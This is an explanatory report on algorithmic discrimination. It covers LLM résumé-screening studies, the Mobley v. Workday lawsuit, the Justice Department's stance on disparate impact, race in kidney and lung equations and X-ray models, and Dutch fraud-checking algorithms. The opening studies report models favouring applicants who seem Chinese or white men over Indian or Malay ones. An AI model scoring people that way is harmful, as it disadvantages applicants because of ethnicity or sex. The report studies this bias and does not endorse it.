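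Two studies of résumés without names reached different conclusions. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) started from 100 invented résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnic groups and one of two sexes. Models could identify both almost perfectly, mostly using languages for ethnicity and activities and hobbies for sex. Across 18 models, candidates who seemed to be Chinese or white men generally did best, while those who seemed to be Indian or Malay did worst. In direct comparisons with a résumé that lacked these details, the best and worst groups' success rates differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points.

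Some of the details could have been relevant to the job, since membership of a robotics club may suggest technical ability. But Tan and colleagues also ran a test that changed only the languages, for jobs with no language requirement, and the version suggesting a Chinese candidate still won most often in all four models. Asking models to explain their decisions did not reliably narrow the gaps, which were slightly larger on average.

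In Chen and Xiao (2026), *Beyond the Name*, all 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney listed English as the only language. Nine models could still identify a candidate's background about three-quarters of the time from descriptions of community work and interests. Background had almost no effect on the scores the models gave, with a common difference between minority and Anglo candidates of less than 0.13 points out of 100. In Tschantz's terms, the descriptions had the capacity to reveal ethnicity, but the models made little or no use of that information when scoring candidates.

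Chen and Xiao also showed that an audit can create a false alarm by forcing models to choose between two equally qualified candidates. When they did this, the selection rate for minority résumés was 0.39 times the rate for Anglo résumés, below the four-fifths threshold. When they allowed ties, most models declared one at least 94% of the time, and the disparity disappeared. The forced choices mainly reflected the order of the candidates and how complete their résumés looked. Forced choice does not explain the results of Tan and colleagues, who allowed ties, but the two studies also used different models, countries and clues.

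### Mobley v. Workday

All these experiments used general-purpose models, and none tested Workday's hiring software, the subject of the main American lawsuit. This human resources software can compare applicants with job postings and help employers sort them. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, sued Workday in 2023. He alleges that employers using its screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, according to HR Dive (2026). Other applicants have since joined the suit, which now alleges disparate impact by race, sex, age and disability.

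Workday denies the claims. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". Workday also told HR Dive that it does not train its tools to use or identify such traits. Like Goldman Sachs's defence of the Apple Card, these statements address only disparate treatment, which the applicants do not allege.

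Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, so the applicants first had to show that they could sue it. The main federal employment laws apply to an employer's agents as well as to the employer. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be an agent because its customers had allegedly given it part of the traditional work of hiring, namely rejecting some applicants and recommending others. A company that sold employers a spreadsheet would not be doing this work. If vendors could not be sued as agents, an applicant might have nobody to hold responsible for the software's design, since the employer did not build it.

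California law leads to a similar result. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that a vendor acting for an employer is directly liable for its own part in the hiring process, even if no one has first proved that the employer broke the law.

On 16 May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people must choose to join. This let the plaintiffs notify other applicants aged 40 or over. More than 15,000 people have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The decision did not establish that Workday had harmed any of them.

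Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, claim disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view. On 6 March 2026 Lin rejected it, relying on earlier decisions and finding the EEOC's long-standing interpretation persuasive. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in early July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately. The appeals court may therefore not consider the question until much later. Even if it agrees with her, age claims would still be harder to win than race claims, because an employer can defend a rule by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age.

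On 22 June 2026, Lin allowed most of the newer claims to continue. Workday had argued that California's law could not protect people who lived and applied for jobs outside the state. Lin held that it could apply because the company allegedly designed and ran its screening tools from its California headquarters. She also let one plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, pursue a claim that the software can screen people out based on proxies for disability, such as medical leave or gaps in employment. She had dismissed an earlier version of this claim in March because it did not explain how the software disadvantaged people with physical disabilities. Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, but only because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add it.

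At this stage the judge mostly had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true and ask whether the law would then give them a claim, so these rulings don't establish whether the software discriminates. To win, the plaintiffs will need to show that particular tools caused a disparity, and Workday can argue that its tools are justified.

The plaintiffs may have trouble getting evidence. Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, but Law360 reports that a federal judge ruled on 1 June that attorney–client privilege protects its bias-testing data, so the plaintiffs cannot use those tests to check the company's claim. They may have to use application records to compare who applied with who advanced, even though many applicants never disclosed their race or disability.

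The case may also become much smaller. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age collective and to refuse nationwide class actions on the other claims. By Bot Mutiny's account, the company argues that millions of applicants to hundreds of employers do not have enough in common. The suit concerns three features: one compares a résumé with a job posting, one measures how well an application fits the job, and one suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday says that two companies built them using different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to set them up. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the age collective.

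Workday's argument about common features seems serious, because a disparity across all its customers might come from how some employers used the tools. But if each applicant has to sue alone, few will have enough data to detect a disparity or enough money to look for one. Lin has also questioned whether the plaintiffs' lawyers can represent a class, saying in January that evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel". By early December, no ruling had been reported on either of Workday's November requests.

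### The Justice Department's case against disparate impact

While Mobley's case has moved forward, the federal government has come to oppose disparate-impact liability, the doctrine the case depends on. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing the doctrine. According to the order, the doctrine in some circumstances creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different results. The CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B as part of the same effort.

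In June 2026 the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact under Title VII are unconstitutional. The opinion's main argument, which resembles the CFPB's about lenders, is that liability for unequal results pressures employers to hire by race. On this view, the government is pushing private companies to do what the Constitution forbids the government from doing.

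The opinion would also make disparate-impact claims much harder to win. An employer could defend a test or background check by showing that it is reasonable or useful, or that it helps serve a valid business purpose. The person suing would have to prove that the specific practice directly caused the disparity, and identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal results. The Civil Rights Act of 1991, by contrast, makes the employer prove business necessity before the person suing has to suggest an alternative. Duke Power could probably have met the Justice Department's standard by saying that it wanted a better-educated workforce.

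The concern about pressure on employers has some basis. New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done best and the city feared a lawsuit. But in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city under Title VII, which suggests that the law can already punish an employer that overreacts. Title VII also explicitly does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance, and the 1991 Act forbids adjusting test scores by race.

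The question that Burrows, the former EEOC chair, asks of any screening device suggests another reply, which is that an employer whose software measures what the job requires can avoid liability without hiring by race. This is persuasive about the law but less persuasive about how companies behave, because proving that a test is necessary can be expensive and a cautious employer may prefer to change the results. The opinion's best point is therefore the cost of the defence, but that seems a better reason to clarify what employers must prove than to abandon the requirement.

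The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts. Two weeks after the department announced it, Lin allowed Mobley's case to continue, and applicants can still bring their own claims under Title VII. The opinion does not directly address the age and disability laws or California's law. Its constitutional argument is weakest for age, because courts let governments distinguish by age much more freely than by race. If the Supreme Court accepted the argument, the race and sex claims under Title VII would be most at risk.

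Applicants have nonetheless lost the EEOC's support. In 2024 the agency filed a brief backing Mobley's attempt to hold Workday responsible, but its current chair, Andrea Lucas, has welcomed the Justice Department's opinion. Applicants who can't find a lawyer willing to sue a large software company may never learn why a program rejected them.

The change could also hurt people the administration says it wants to protect. Title VII covers white applicants and men as fully as anyone else, and they were the ones who lost interviews in Karvonen and Marks's tests. An employer could adopt such a model in good faith, instruct it not to discriminate and receive explanations that never mention race or sex. A white man rejected by the model would struggle to prove that anyone intended to discriminate, so disparate impact might be his best claim.

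## Taking race out of medical formulas, and finding it in X-rays

American lenders and employers generally keep race out of their models, but doctors have long used formulas that include it. These formulas use a test result to estimate how well an organ works or how likely a disease is, and some produce different estimates for Black and white patients with the same result. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based formulas. Medicine is a good place to study the effects of deleting race from a formula, because researchers can sometimes directly measure what the formula estimates and check its accuracy for each group.

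### The kidney equation

Doctors judge kidneys by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which is how much fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, in millilitres, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, the standard American equation of 2009 was:

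estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if he is Black

The last factor raised every Black patient's result by 15.9%, which made the kidneys look healthier. In the studies behind the equation, Black participants had more creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured GFR. ConsultantLive traces the adjustment to 1990s research that attributed this difference to greater muscle mass, an explanation it calls a misconception and a stereotype. The factor corrected for the average difference, whatever its cause, but applied the same correction to every Black patient regardless of muscle mass.

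It also affected who could get a transplant. American patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney once their GFR falls to about 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6, the equation gives a GFR of 18.5 if he is not Black, so he can start waiting. If he is Black, it gives 21.4, and he can't start until his creatinine rises to just over 3.8. If his GFR fell by one point a year, that would take about 17 months.

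For some patients the delay was much longer. Good Morning America reported on a woman named Evans, whose wait officially began in April 2019. Without the race factor, it would have begun in 2015. By her account, people with her blood type waited four to five years on average, so she could already have had a kidney by 2023.

### What the replacement did to accuracy

In 2021 the equation's developers tested two ways of removing race. First, they deleted the race factor and left the rest of the equation unchanged, as some hospitals had already done. Second, they fitted a new equation to the same data without using race. They compared the results with measured GFR in 4,050 people, 579 of them Black, whose data had not been used to develop the equations. The table shows the median error in millilitres per minute.

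| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, factor deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
| 2021, refitted, with cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |

Deleting the factor nearly doubled the size of the error for Black participants and reversed its direction. Refitting the equation halved that error but left everyone else with an error about as large as the one that remained. The gap between the two groups' errors was 7.6 in both cases. Like a blind insurance price, the refitted equation produces estimates that fall between those that would be accurate for each group, and the share of Black participants in the data determines how the error is divided.

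The equation in the last row of the table adds cystatin C, a protein that also builds up when the kidneys fail but whose level depends much less on race. With both substances in the equation, the gap between the groups' errors was 3.0, about the same as with the old race factor, and the estimates came within 30% of measured GFR for about 91% of people in each group. With the old equation, the figures were 85% for Black participants and 90% for the others. Race had been a proxy for information missing from the creatinine test, and a second blood test was a better source of it. But the cystatin C test was not yet widely used in 2021, and the version most like the old equation uses creatinine alone.

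That version helps some patients and holds back others. These are its results for men of 50 on either side of the transplant threshold:

| Patient | 2009 equation | 2021 equation |
|---|---|---|
| Black, creatinine 3.6 | 21.4 | 19.7 |
| Not Black, creatinine 3.6 | 18.5 | 19.7 |
| Black, creatinine 3.5 | 22.2 | 20.4 |
| Not Black, creatinine 3.5 | 19.1 | 20.4 |

The Black man in the first row can now join the waiting list, while the man in the last row has to wait longer to join it. Nationally, the developers projected that the new equation would raise the number of Black adults classed as having chronic kidney disease from 4.6 to 5.2 million, and lower the number of others from 25.2 to 22.0 million. An earlier diagnosis can bring earlier treatment, but a result that is too low can rule out drugs that a patient could safely take.

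Which equation is fairer to Black patients depends on the effects of its errors as well as their size. The old equation overestimated their kidney function by about as much as the new one underestimates it, but overestimates delay a transplant, while underestimates bring it forward. The test also provides little evidence about patients near the threshold, because only 14 of the 579 Black participants had a measured GFR below 30. Researchers still disagree about the drawbacks of dropping race from creatinine equations, as *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* explains, but they agree that cystatin C is promising.

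### Giving back lost waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the American transplant system, banned race-based kidney equations on 27 July 2022 (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*). The ban did not help Black patients who had already joined the waiting list late. Waiting time is a major factor in who gets a kidney, as the network's president said in UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*. From 5 January 2023, the network therefore required hospitals to identify which of these patients would have qualified sooner without the race factor and to backdate their waiting times.

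By June 2025, hospitals had corrected the waiting times of 21,119 people, according to HealthDay's account of a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues. Word In Black (2026) reports a median gain of 1.7 years. The American Kidney Fund says the policy was associated with about five more transplants for every 1,000 listings among Black patients. The policy was not tested in a randomised trial, so other changes in those years may have contributed. The correction also did not increase the supply of kidneys, and moving some people up the list meant moving others down.

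In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, only 109 of the 274 Black patients eligible for a correction at one hospital received one. Another 104 lacked the old laboratory results needed to prove when they would have qualified, and the rest had already had a transplant, left the list or died. One patient who did have the records was credited with an additional 21 years of waiting time.

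### Who gains and loses from race-neutral lung tests

Lung tests raise the same problem, but there is no convenient second test to solve it. A patient blows hard into a machine, and the doctor compares the volume of air with what a healthy person of the same age, sex and height would blow out. The international equations of 2012 also adjusted for race, and predicted lower volumes for Black and Asian people than for white and Hispanic people. Their replacement, published in 2022, uses the same data but in effect averages across the groups.

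Suppose a Black man blows out 2.9 litres in the first second. The old equation predicts 3.5 litres for him, and the new one predicts 3.9, so his result falls from 83% of the predicted amount to 74%. Doctors usually treat 80% or more as normal, so the same breath now counts as a sign of impairment. The new equation predicts less for a white man than the old one did, so a result that used to look impaired may now look normal.

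Researchers applied both sets of equations to national survey data representing 249 million Americans. They estimated that switching equations could alter whether 12.5 million people count as having impaired breathing, and change the medical impairment ratings of 8.2 million. The table shows some of the net effects.

| Outcome | Black Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Low lung volume without blocked airways | +2.34 million | −5.37 million |
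| Moderate or severe chronic obstructive lung disease | +428,000 | −1.10 million |
| Lungs too weak for firefighting | +754,000 | −1.27 million |
| Moderate or severe medical impairment | +638,000 | −938,000 |
| Disability payments to veterans, per year | +$1.10 billion | −$0.52 billion |

The same lower score can get a Black veteran a larger disability payment and keep a Black applicant from becoming a firefighter. The 754,000 figure covers adults exposed to dust or fumes at work, most of whom will never apply to be firefighters. About 150,000 white veterans would lose roughly $2,000 or $4,100 a year each. In an earlier experiment, surgeons who saw race-neutral results were less likely to recommend removing a Black patient's lung cancer. This could spare the patient a dangerous operation or deny them one that would have cured them.

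The size of these effects is uncertain, and the Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned the estimates, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*. The direction is clearer, and a later study of 1,533 children found the same pattern. In *Race-Specific and Race-Neutral Equations for Lung Function and Asthma Diagnosis*, Chang, Burkle and colleagues (2025) report that the new equation identified reduced lung function in two to four times as many Black children with asthma or its symptoms as the old one did.

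The old and new equations predicted breathing problems, hospital visits and deaths about equally well, because switching between them mostly moves the cut-off for each group. The new equations detect more real disease among Black people but also produce more false positives, and they produce fewer of both among white people.

The choice depends partly on whether the "healthy" people used to build the old equations were healthy. If the Black participants included more people with undetected lung damage, the old equations treated that damage as normal for their race. This would be a form of label bias, and an equation that includes race would preserve it. If the participants were equally healthy, many of the new findings in Black patients are false alarms. Knowing which equations better predict who falls ill would help decide between these explanations, but the results of existing comparisons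 are too close to tell. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, describes how a team of doctors and researchers persuaded the American Medical Association to modify its guides to rating impairment. It also quotes the team's warning against relying too heavily on any cut-off.

### When the records are worse for one group

The best case for keeping race in a model is that the quality of its other inputs may vary with race. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied how to predict colorectal cancer. Someone with an affected relative has a higher risk, so doctors ask about family history. But "none" on a patient's file may mean that no relative had the disease, that the patient didn't know or that nobody asked. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* examined the records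 of 522,105 patients and found that the availability and detail of family history varied with race, sex and language.

Zink and colleagues used data on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Black participants were more likely than white participants to say they did not know their family history (7.2% against 4.4%). They were less likely to report an affected relative (5.9% against 8.4%), although a slightly larger share of them developed the cancer within ten years. A reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74 among white participants but made no detectable difference among Black participants.

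A blind model has to give family history the same weight for everyone. In this study, it multiplied the odds by 1.26, which was too little for white participants and too much for Black participants, but it still underestimated Black participants' risk overall. An aware model that could weight family history differently by race was better calibrated for both groups, and it raised the Black share of people in the top half of predicted risk from 66% to 74%. If doctors used these scores to choose whom to screen, fewer Black patients would be screened if race were deleted.

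Missing family histories probably don't explain the whole result. Suppose that 10% of the Black participants had an affected relative, rather than the 5.9% who reported one, and that this raised their risk as much as it did for white participants. Those who reported a relative would still have about 1.7 times the risk of those who did not, because few people who reported none would have one. For the link to almost disappear, many of the positive reports would also have to be wrong, or something else, such as differences in screening, would have to affect the result. Zink and colleagues found similar results when they coded family history in other ways and accounted for income, education and insurance. Their case for a race-aware model does not depend on the cause, because the race-blind model makes errors either way.

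### When better scores change few decisions

A more accurate risk score helps a patient only if it changes the doctor's decision. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) starts with a race-blind model that predicts diabetes from age and body mass index. Its scores were badly wrong for some groups. Among Asian Americans with a predicted risk of 1%, about 2% had diabetes, while among white Americans with a predicted risk of 2%, just under 1.5% did. Adding family history, income and other details did not fix this, but adding race did.

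The gain was nonetheless small. The researchers treated finding a case of diabetes as worth 70 times the cost of screening one person, so screening is worthwhile above a risk of 1 in 70, or about 1.4%. If screening costs $100, an Asian patient with a true risk of 2% gains 0.02 × $7,000 − $100 = $40 from it on average. The patient misses out on that $40 under the blind model, which puts the risk at 1% and so doesn't recommend screening. A patient with a risk of 10% would gain $600, but both models would recommend screening. Only people near the threshold get a different recommendation, and their expected benefit from screening is close to its cost.

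The two models made the same recommendation for 84% of Asian, 93% of white, 96% of Hispanic and 97% of Black people. Adding race was worth about $1.50 per person on average, but nearly $8 for each Asian person and close to nothing for Black and Hispanic people. These sums are small for an individual, but $1.50 per person comes to $150 million across 100 million adults.

*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern for other diseases. Whether or not the model used race, 98% of people got the same advice on drugs to prevent heart disease, 97% on drugs to prevent breast cancer and 95% on lung cancer scans. For heart disease, the benefit of the race-blind model was equivalent to 388 people in every 10,000 getting a treatment they needed, with no downside. Adding race increased that benefit by the equivalent of two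 more people in every 10,000.

Rationing changes the result because the cut-off then depends on supply, and many people just below it would benefit greatly from treatment. If heart drugs were limited to the quarter of people at highest risk, the benefit of adding race would be about 80 in every 10,000 among Black patients. Organ transplants are the standard example of rationing, so it is more important to find out how accurate the 2021 kidney equation is near a GFR of 20.

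These calculations assume that the aware models are right. If a difference between groups comes from label bias, adding race can make the predictions worse, as it probably would have in the hospital algorithm that treated low spending as a sign of good health. The argument also leaves out harms that are hard to measure in dollars. In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor who welcomes new race-neutral guidelines on heart disease describes dreading the point in an appointment when the question "Black, White, or other?" appeared on the screen. The 2023 diabetes study suggests that if this question makes patients trust their doctors less, a gain of a few dollars may not be worth it. This seems right for ordinary screening decisions, at least where no group loses much. It is less convincing for diabetes screening of Asian Americans, because the blind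 model gives one in six of them a different recommendation.

### Race in X-rays

Race can't be removed from an X-ray by deleting one number, as it can from an equation with a race factor of 1.159. Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray, but Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to do so using patients' self-reported race. Given chest X-rays from a Black patient and a patient of another race, the models correctly identified the Black patient's between 94% and 99% of the time. They did almost as well on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of the training images. Models also identified race from chest scans, mammograms and X-rays of hands and necks, though less accurately.

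The researchers tried to find out how. They first tested whether race could be inferred from other facts about the patients:

- Body mass index alone gave the right answer 55% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.
- Breast density and age together gave it 61% of the time for mammograms.
- The diseases recorded for each patient gave it at most 61% of the time.
- Age, sex, disease and build combined gave it about 65% of the time.

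Black patients have denser bones on average, but hiding the brightest parts of the image, where bone shows up, left accuracy at about 95%. Differences between hospitals or machines did not explain the result either. Disease may account for part of it, since accuracy dropped to 75% for a model trained on data with the same mix of diseases in each group.

Degrading the images did not reliably hide race from the models. They could usually predict race almost as well from a ninth of an image as from the whole. They did better than chance on images reduced to 4 × 4 pixels, and they still performed well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues conclude that removing racial information from medical images may be impossible.

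A model may be able to recognise race without using it, a distinction Tschantz draws for proxies in general. These models had been trained to identify race, whereas a diagnostic model is trained to find disease. Earlier research had shown that chest X-ray models miss disease more often in Black and female patients. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that recognising race contributes to this, but their experiments did not test it. Ceccon and colleagues' experiments with altered chest X-ray labels are a reason to take this suspicion seriously. If doctors had missed more disease in one racial group, a model trained on their diagnoses could learn to do the same, even if it was not given patients' race.

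Later work suggests that race is easier to find in some kinds of medical data than in others. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, report that models can learn race from vital signs alone. But *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models trained on ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex well but race much less accurately. The models apparently relied on other characteristics that differed between racial groups, and their predictions of race did not generalize well to another institution.

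If a model infers race from characteristics that vary from place to place, a correction developed at one hospital may not work at another, where the model may be able to infer race from different characteristics. Gichoya and colleagues recommend checking each model's results by race, sex and age, and including patients' reported race in image collections where possible.

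## Fraud checks by the Dutch state

A benefit claimant flagged by a fraud model gets an investigation and perhaps a demand for money, whereas a patient flagged by a medical model usually gets something useful, such as a scan or a drug. Dutch authorities have used very different methods to choose whom to investigate. The national tax authority's model used nationality. The student finance agency used facts associated with ethnicity, though not ethnicity itself. Amsterdam tried to build a model that would treat every group fairly.

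### Nationality and the childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. It used an algorithm to pick out high-risk applications, and one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that this was unlawful and discriminatory, since the tax authority did not need applicants' nationality for this purpose. The regulator also found that officials had used nationality to look for organised fraud, and had kept records of Dutch people's second nationalities for years after they should have deleted them. In December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

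According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the state wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, and most of them were migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty. The entire government resigned over the affair in 2021. The algorithm's nationality indicator can't account for all of this harm, because the algorithm only helped to choose whose claims to examine, and officials decided whom to accuse and how much to reclaim.

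A model that raises applicants' risk scores for not being Dutch treats them worse because of their nationality, even if non-Dutch applicants make more mistakes on average. Where the law protects nationality, as it does in Britain and the Netherlands, this is direct discrimination. But the EU race directive expressly excludes differences in treatment based on nationality, so a parent relying on it would have to argue that nationality was a proxy for ethnic origin.

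The Data Protection Authority did not have to settle that point, because it enforces privacy law. The case against SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, also succeeded on privacy grounds. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains that a court in The Hague ruled in February 2020 that the legislation behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and respecting privacy.

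### How DUO chose students to visit

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a grant about €200 a month larger, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). The student finance agency, DUO, sent inspectors to check whether students lived where they said. From 2012 to 2023 it used a risk score to help decide whom to check. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists the criteria as type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. Vocational students and students who lived close to their parents counted as riskier. Age is a protected attribute in some settings, but the dispute was about ethnic background, which DUO neither used in the score nor recorded.

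The Dutch Ministry of Education told parliament that the system followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. Staff then decided which of the selected students to visit. One reason not to visit was that the student lived in a student house. Living with a brother or an aunt counted as a possible risk, although the law entitled these students to the larger grant.

Distance is a plausible criterion, since a student who claims to live very near their parents may have had little reason to move out. But students with a migration background tended to live closer to their parents, according to official statistics cited in Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted*.

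Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 students have a migration background. Of these, 60% live near their parents, compared with 15% of the other students. DUO checks 10% of the students who live near their parents and 2% of the rest. It will then check

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%

of the students with a migration background, but only

0.15 × 10% + 0.85 × 2% = 3.2%

of the others. Students with a migration background are more than twice as likely to face a check, although DUO applies the same rule to everyone.

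Journalists exposed the real pattern, but had to rely partly on surnames because DUO had no data on ethnicity. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, stopped the algorithm and commissioned the accountancy firm PwC to investigate. PwC found that DUO had probably checked applicants in neighbourhoods with many residents of migrant background more often than the risk profile alone would predict. The government said in the Ministry of Education's *kabinetsreactie onderzoek naar controleproces uitwonendenbeurs* that the investigations had not shown direct discrimination. In March 2024, it accepted that there had been indirect discrimination and apologised.

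Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, then linked DUO's files to data on students' migration background. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that students of non-European descent received more visits than others even when their risk scores were low.

That result casts doubt on the government's choice of label. If students with similar scores received different numbers of visits, the score can't fully explain the difference. Staff may have followed other neutral rules, such as the one about student houses, which happened to favour students without a migration background. They may also have been more suspicious of some names or neighbourhoods. Kelly-Lyth's *Algorithmic discrimination* (2025) points out that direct discrimination in EU law covers implicit bias. The figures do not prove that DUO's staff discriminated directly, but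 they are a good reason to ask how staff chose whom to visit. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) goes further and argues that DUO's profiling was racial discrimination.

In November 2024 the government decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand that had resulted from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023, because DUO had obtained its evidence unlawfully. Students who had broken the rules will therefore get their money back too. According to LINDA.'s *studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug*, the government set aside €61 million for more than 10,000 students, or roughly €6,000 each. The Dutch Ministry of Education's letter to parliament, *Studiefinanciering* (2026), says that repayments began in September 2025 and acknowledges that students may have suffered other financial and personal harm.

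### When a proxy counts as the attribute itself

The tax authority used nationality openly, which looks like direct discrimination, while DUO used distance from home, which looks like indirect discrimination. Most scholars treat algorithmic bias mainly as a problem of indirect discrimination. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022) argue that this approach is legally flawed and undesirable, because some biased algorithms in common use may discriminate directly.

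In the best-known British example, Eastleigh Borough Council let people swim free once they reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Peter James had to pay 75p while his wife got in free, though both were 61. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords held that the council had directly discriminated against him because of his sex, even though it wanted to help pensioners and had no wish to favour women. The council's rule treated men and women differently because the pension age did.

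British courts have since asked whether a criterion "exactly corresponds" with a protected attribute. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, explain that this means everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the attribute, but it need not disadvantage everyone who has it. The pool's rule disadvantaged only men, though it made no difference to men of 40 or 70.

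Amazon's experimental hiring models would probably fail this test. They gave lower scores to graduates of two women's colleges, so the people harmed by this were presumably all women, even if the models weren't given applicants' sex. DUO's distance rule would pass, because the students living near their parents in the example include 1,200 with a migration background and 1,200 without one.

The EU's Court of Justice has been less strict about exact correspondence. In 2021 it held that an employer's ban on all visible religious, philosophical and political symbols at work was not direct discrimination, but that a ban on only large, conspicuous ones could be, because some religions require a head covering. Such a ban would also affect an atheist with a large political badge, so it does not correspond exactly with religion.

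But in *Jyske Finans* (2017), the same court held that a person's country of birth does not by itself show that they belong to a particular ethnic group. That reasoning could defeat a parent who argued under the race directive that the tax authority had used nationality as a proxy for ethnic origin. Whether the use of the childcare algorithm was direct discrimination depends on which law applies, even though it looks like the simplest case.

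### Tests of capacity and use

Weerts and colleagues turn these cases into two tests, which they call proxy capacity and proxy use. The tests are based on Tschantz's distinction between what a feature could reveal and what a model does with it, and a claimant would have to pass both.

To show capacity, the claimant must prove an "inextricable link" between the feature and the protected attribute. Weerts and colleagues think that courts want more than a strong correlation. Judges often ask whether the criterion would still have applied if the person had not had the protected attribute. James would already have reached pension age at 61 if he had been a woman, but someone born in Laos might still have been born there if they had belonged to another ethnic group. No court has clearly stated this requirement, and Weerts and colleagues warn that the case law is inconsistent.

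Features can also pass the capacity test in combination. If a school admitted only boys until 2000, an applicant who attended it and is now over 50 must be a man, although attendance reveals little about a young applicant's sex. A model could find such a combination without its developer noticing, and it is unclear how complicated a combination the courts would accept. This matters because many features together can reveal an attribute almost perfectly, as chest X-rays revealed sex in Ceccon and colleagues' experiments. If a diagnostic model used the same information to give women worse scores, it would also give a few men worse scores by mistake. Under a strict reading of the British test, those few errors could make the discrimination indirect rather than direct. They seem a poor reason to give the defendant a much wider defence.

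To show that a decision used a proxy, the claimant must prove that the proxy significantly influenced the result. It is not enough for the attribute to be part of the background. In one British case, a manager dismissed a female employee after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that she would have kept her job if she had been a man, but the tribunal held that the cause was the end of the relationship, not her sex.

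An investigator can often test whether a model uses a feature by changing that feature and running the model again, as Collier did with sex and race at St George's. Deleting the word "women's" from a résumé is equally easy. Changing only the skin colour in a photograph is much harder, because thousands of pixels carry that information.

### A method that alters proxies instead of deleting them

Lenders need a way to find proxies among thousands of features before they are sued. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test of capacity that looks for the value of each feature that most reveals group membership. Averages can miss such values. In one simulated feature, group members made up about 91% of the people within a certain range of values, but the feature's overall correlation with membership was only 0.02.

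Sharma's test flags a feature if the group's share of the people with any one value, or within any one range, reaches a threshold T:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of everyone in the data. B, the strength of evidence required, is how many times as common the value must be among group members as among other people.

In the student example, π is 0.2 and living near one's parents is four times as common among students with a migration background as among other students (60% against 15%). Half of the students living near their parents therefore have a migration background. If the tester sets B at 3, the threshold is 0.6 / 1.4, or 43%, so the test flags distance as a proxy. Setting B at 19 raises the threshold to 83%, and the test does not flag distance.

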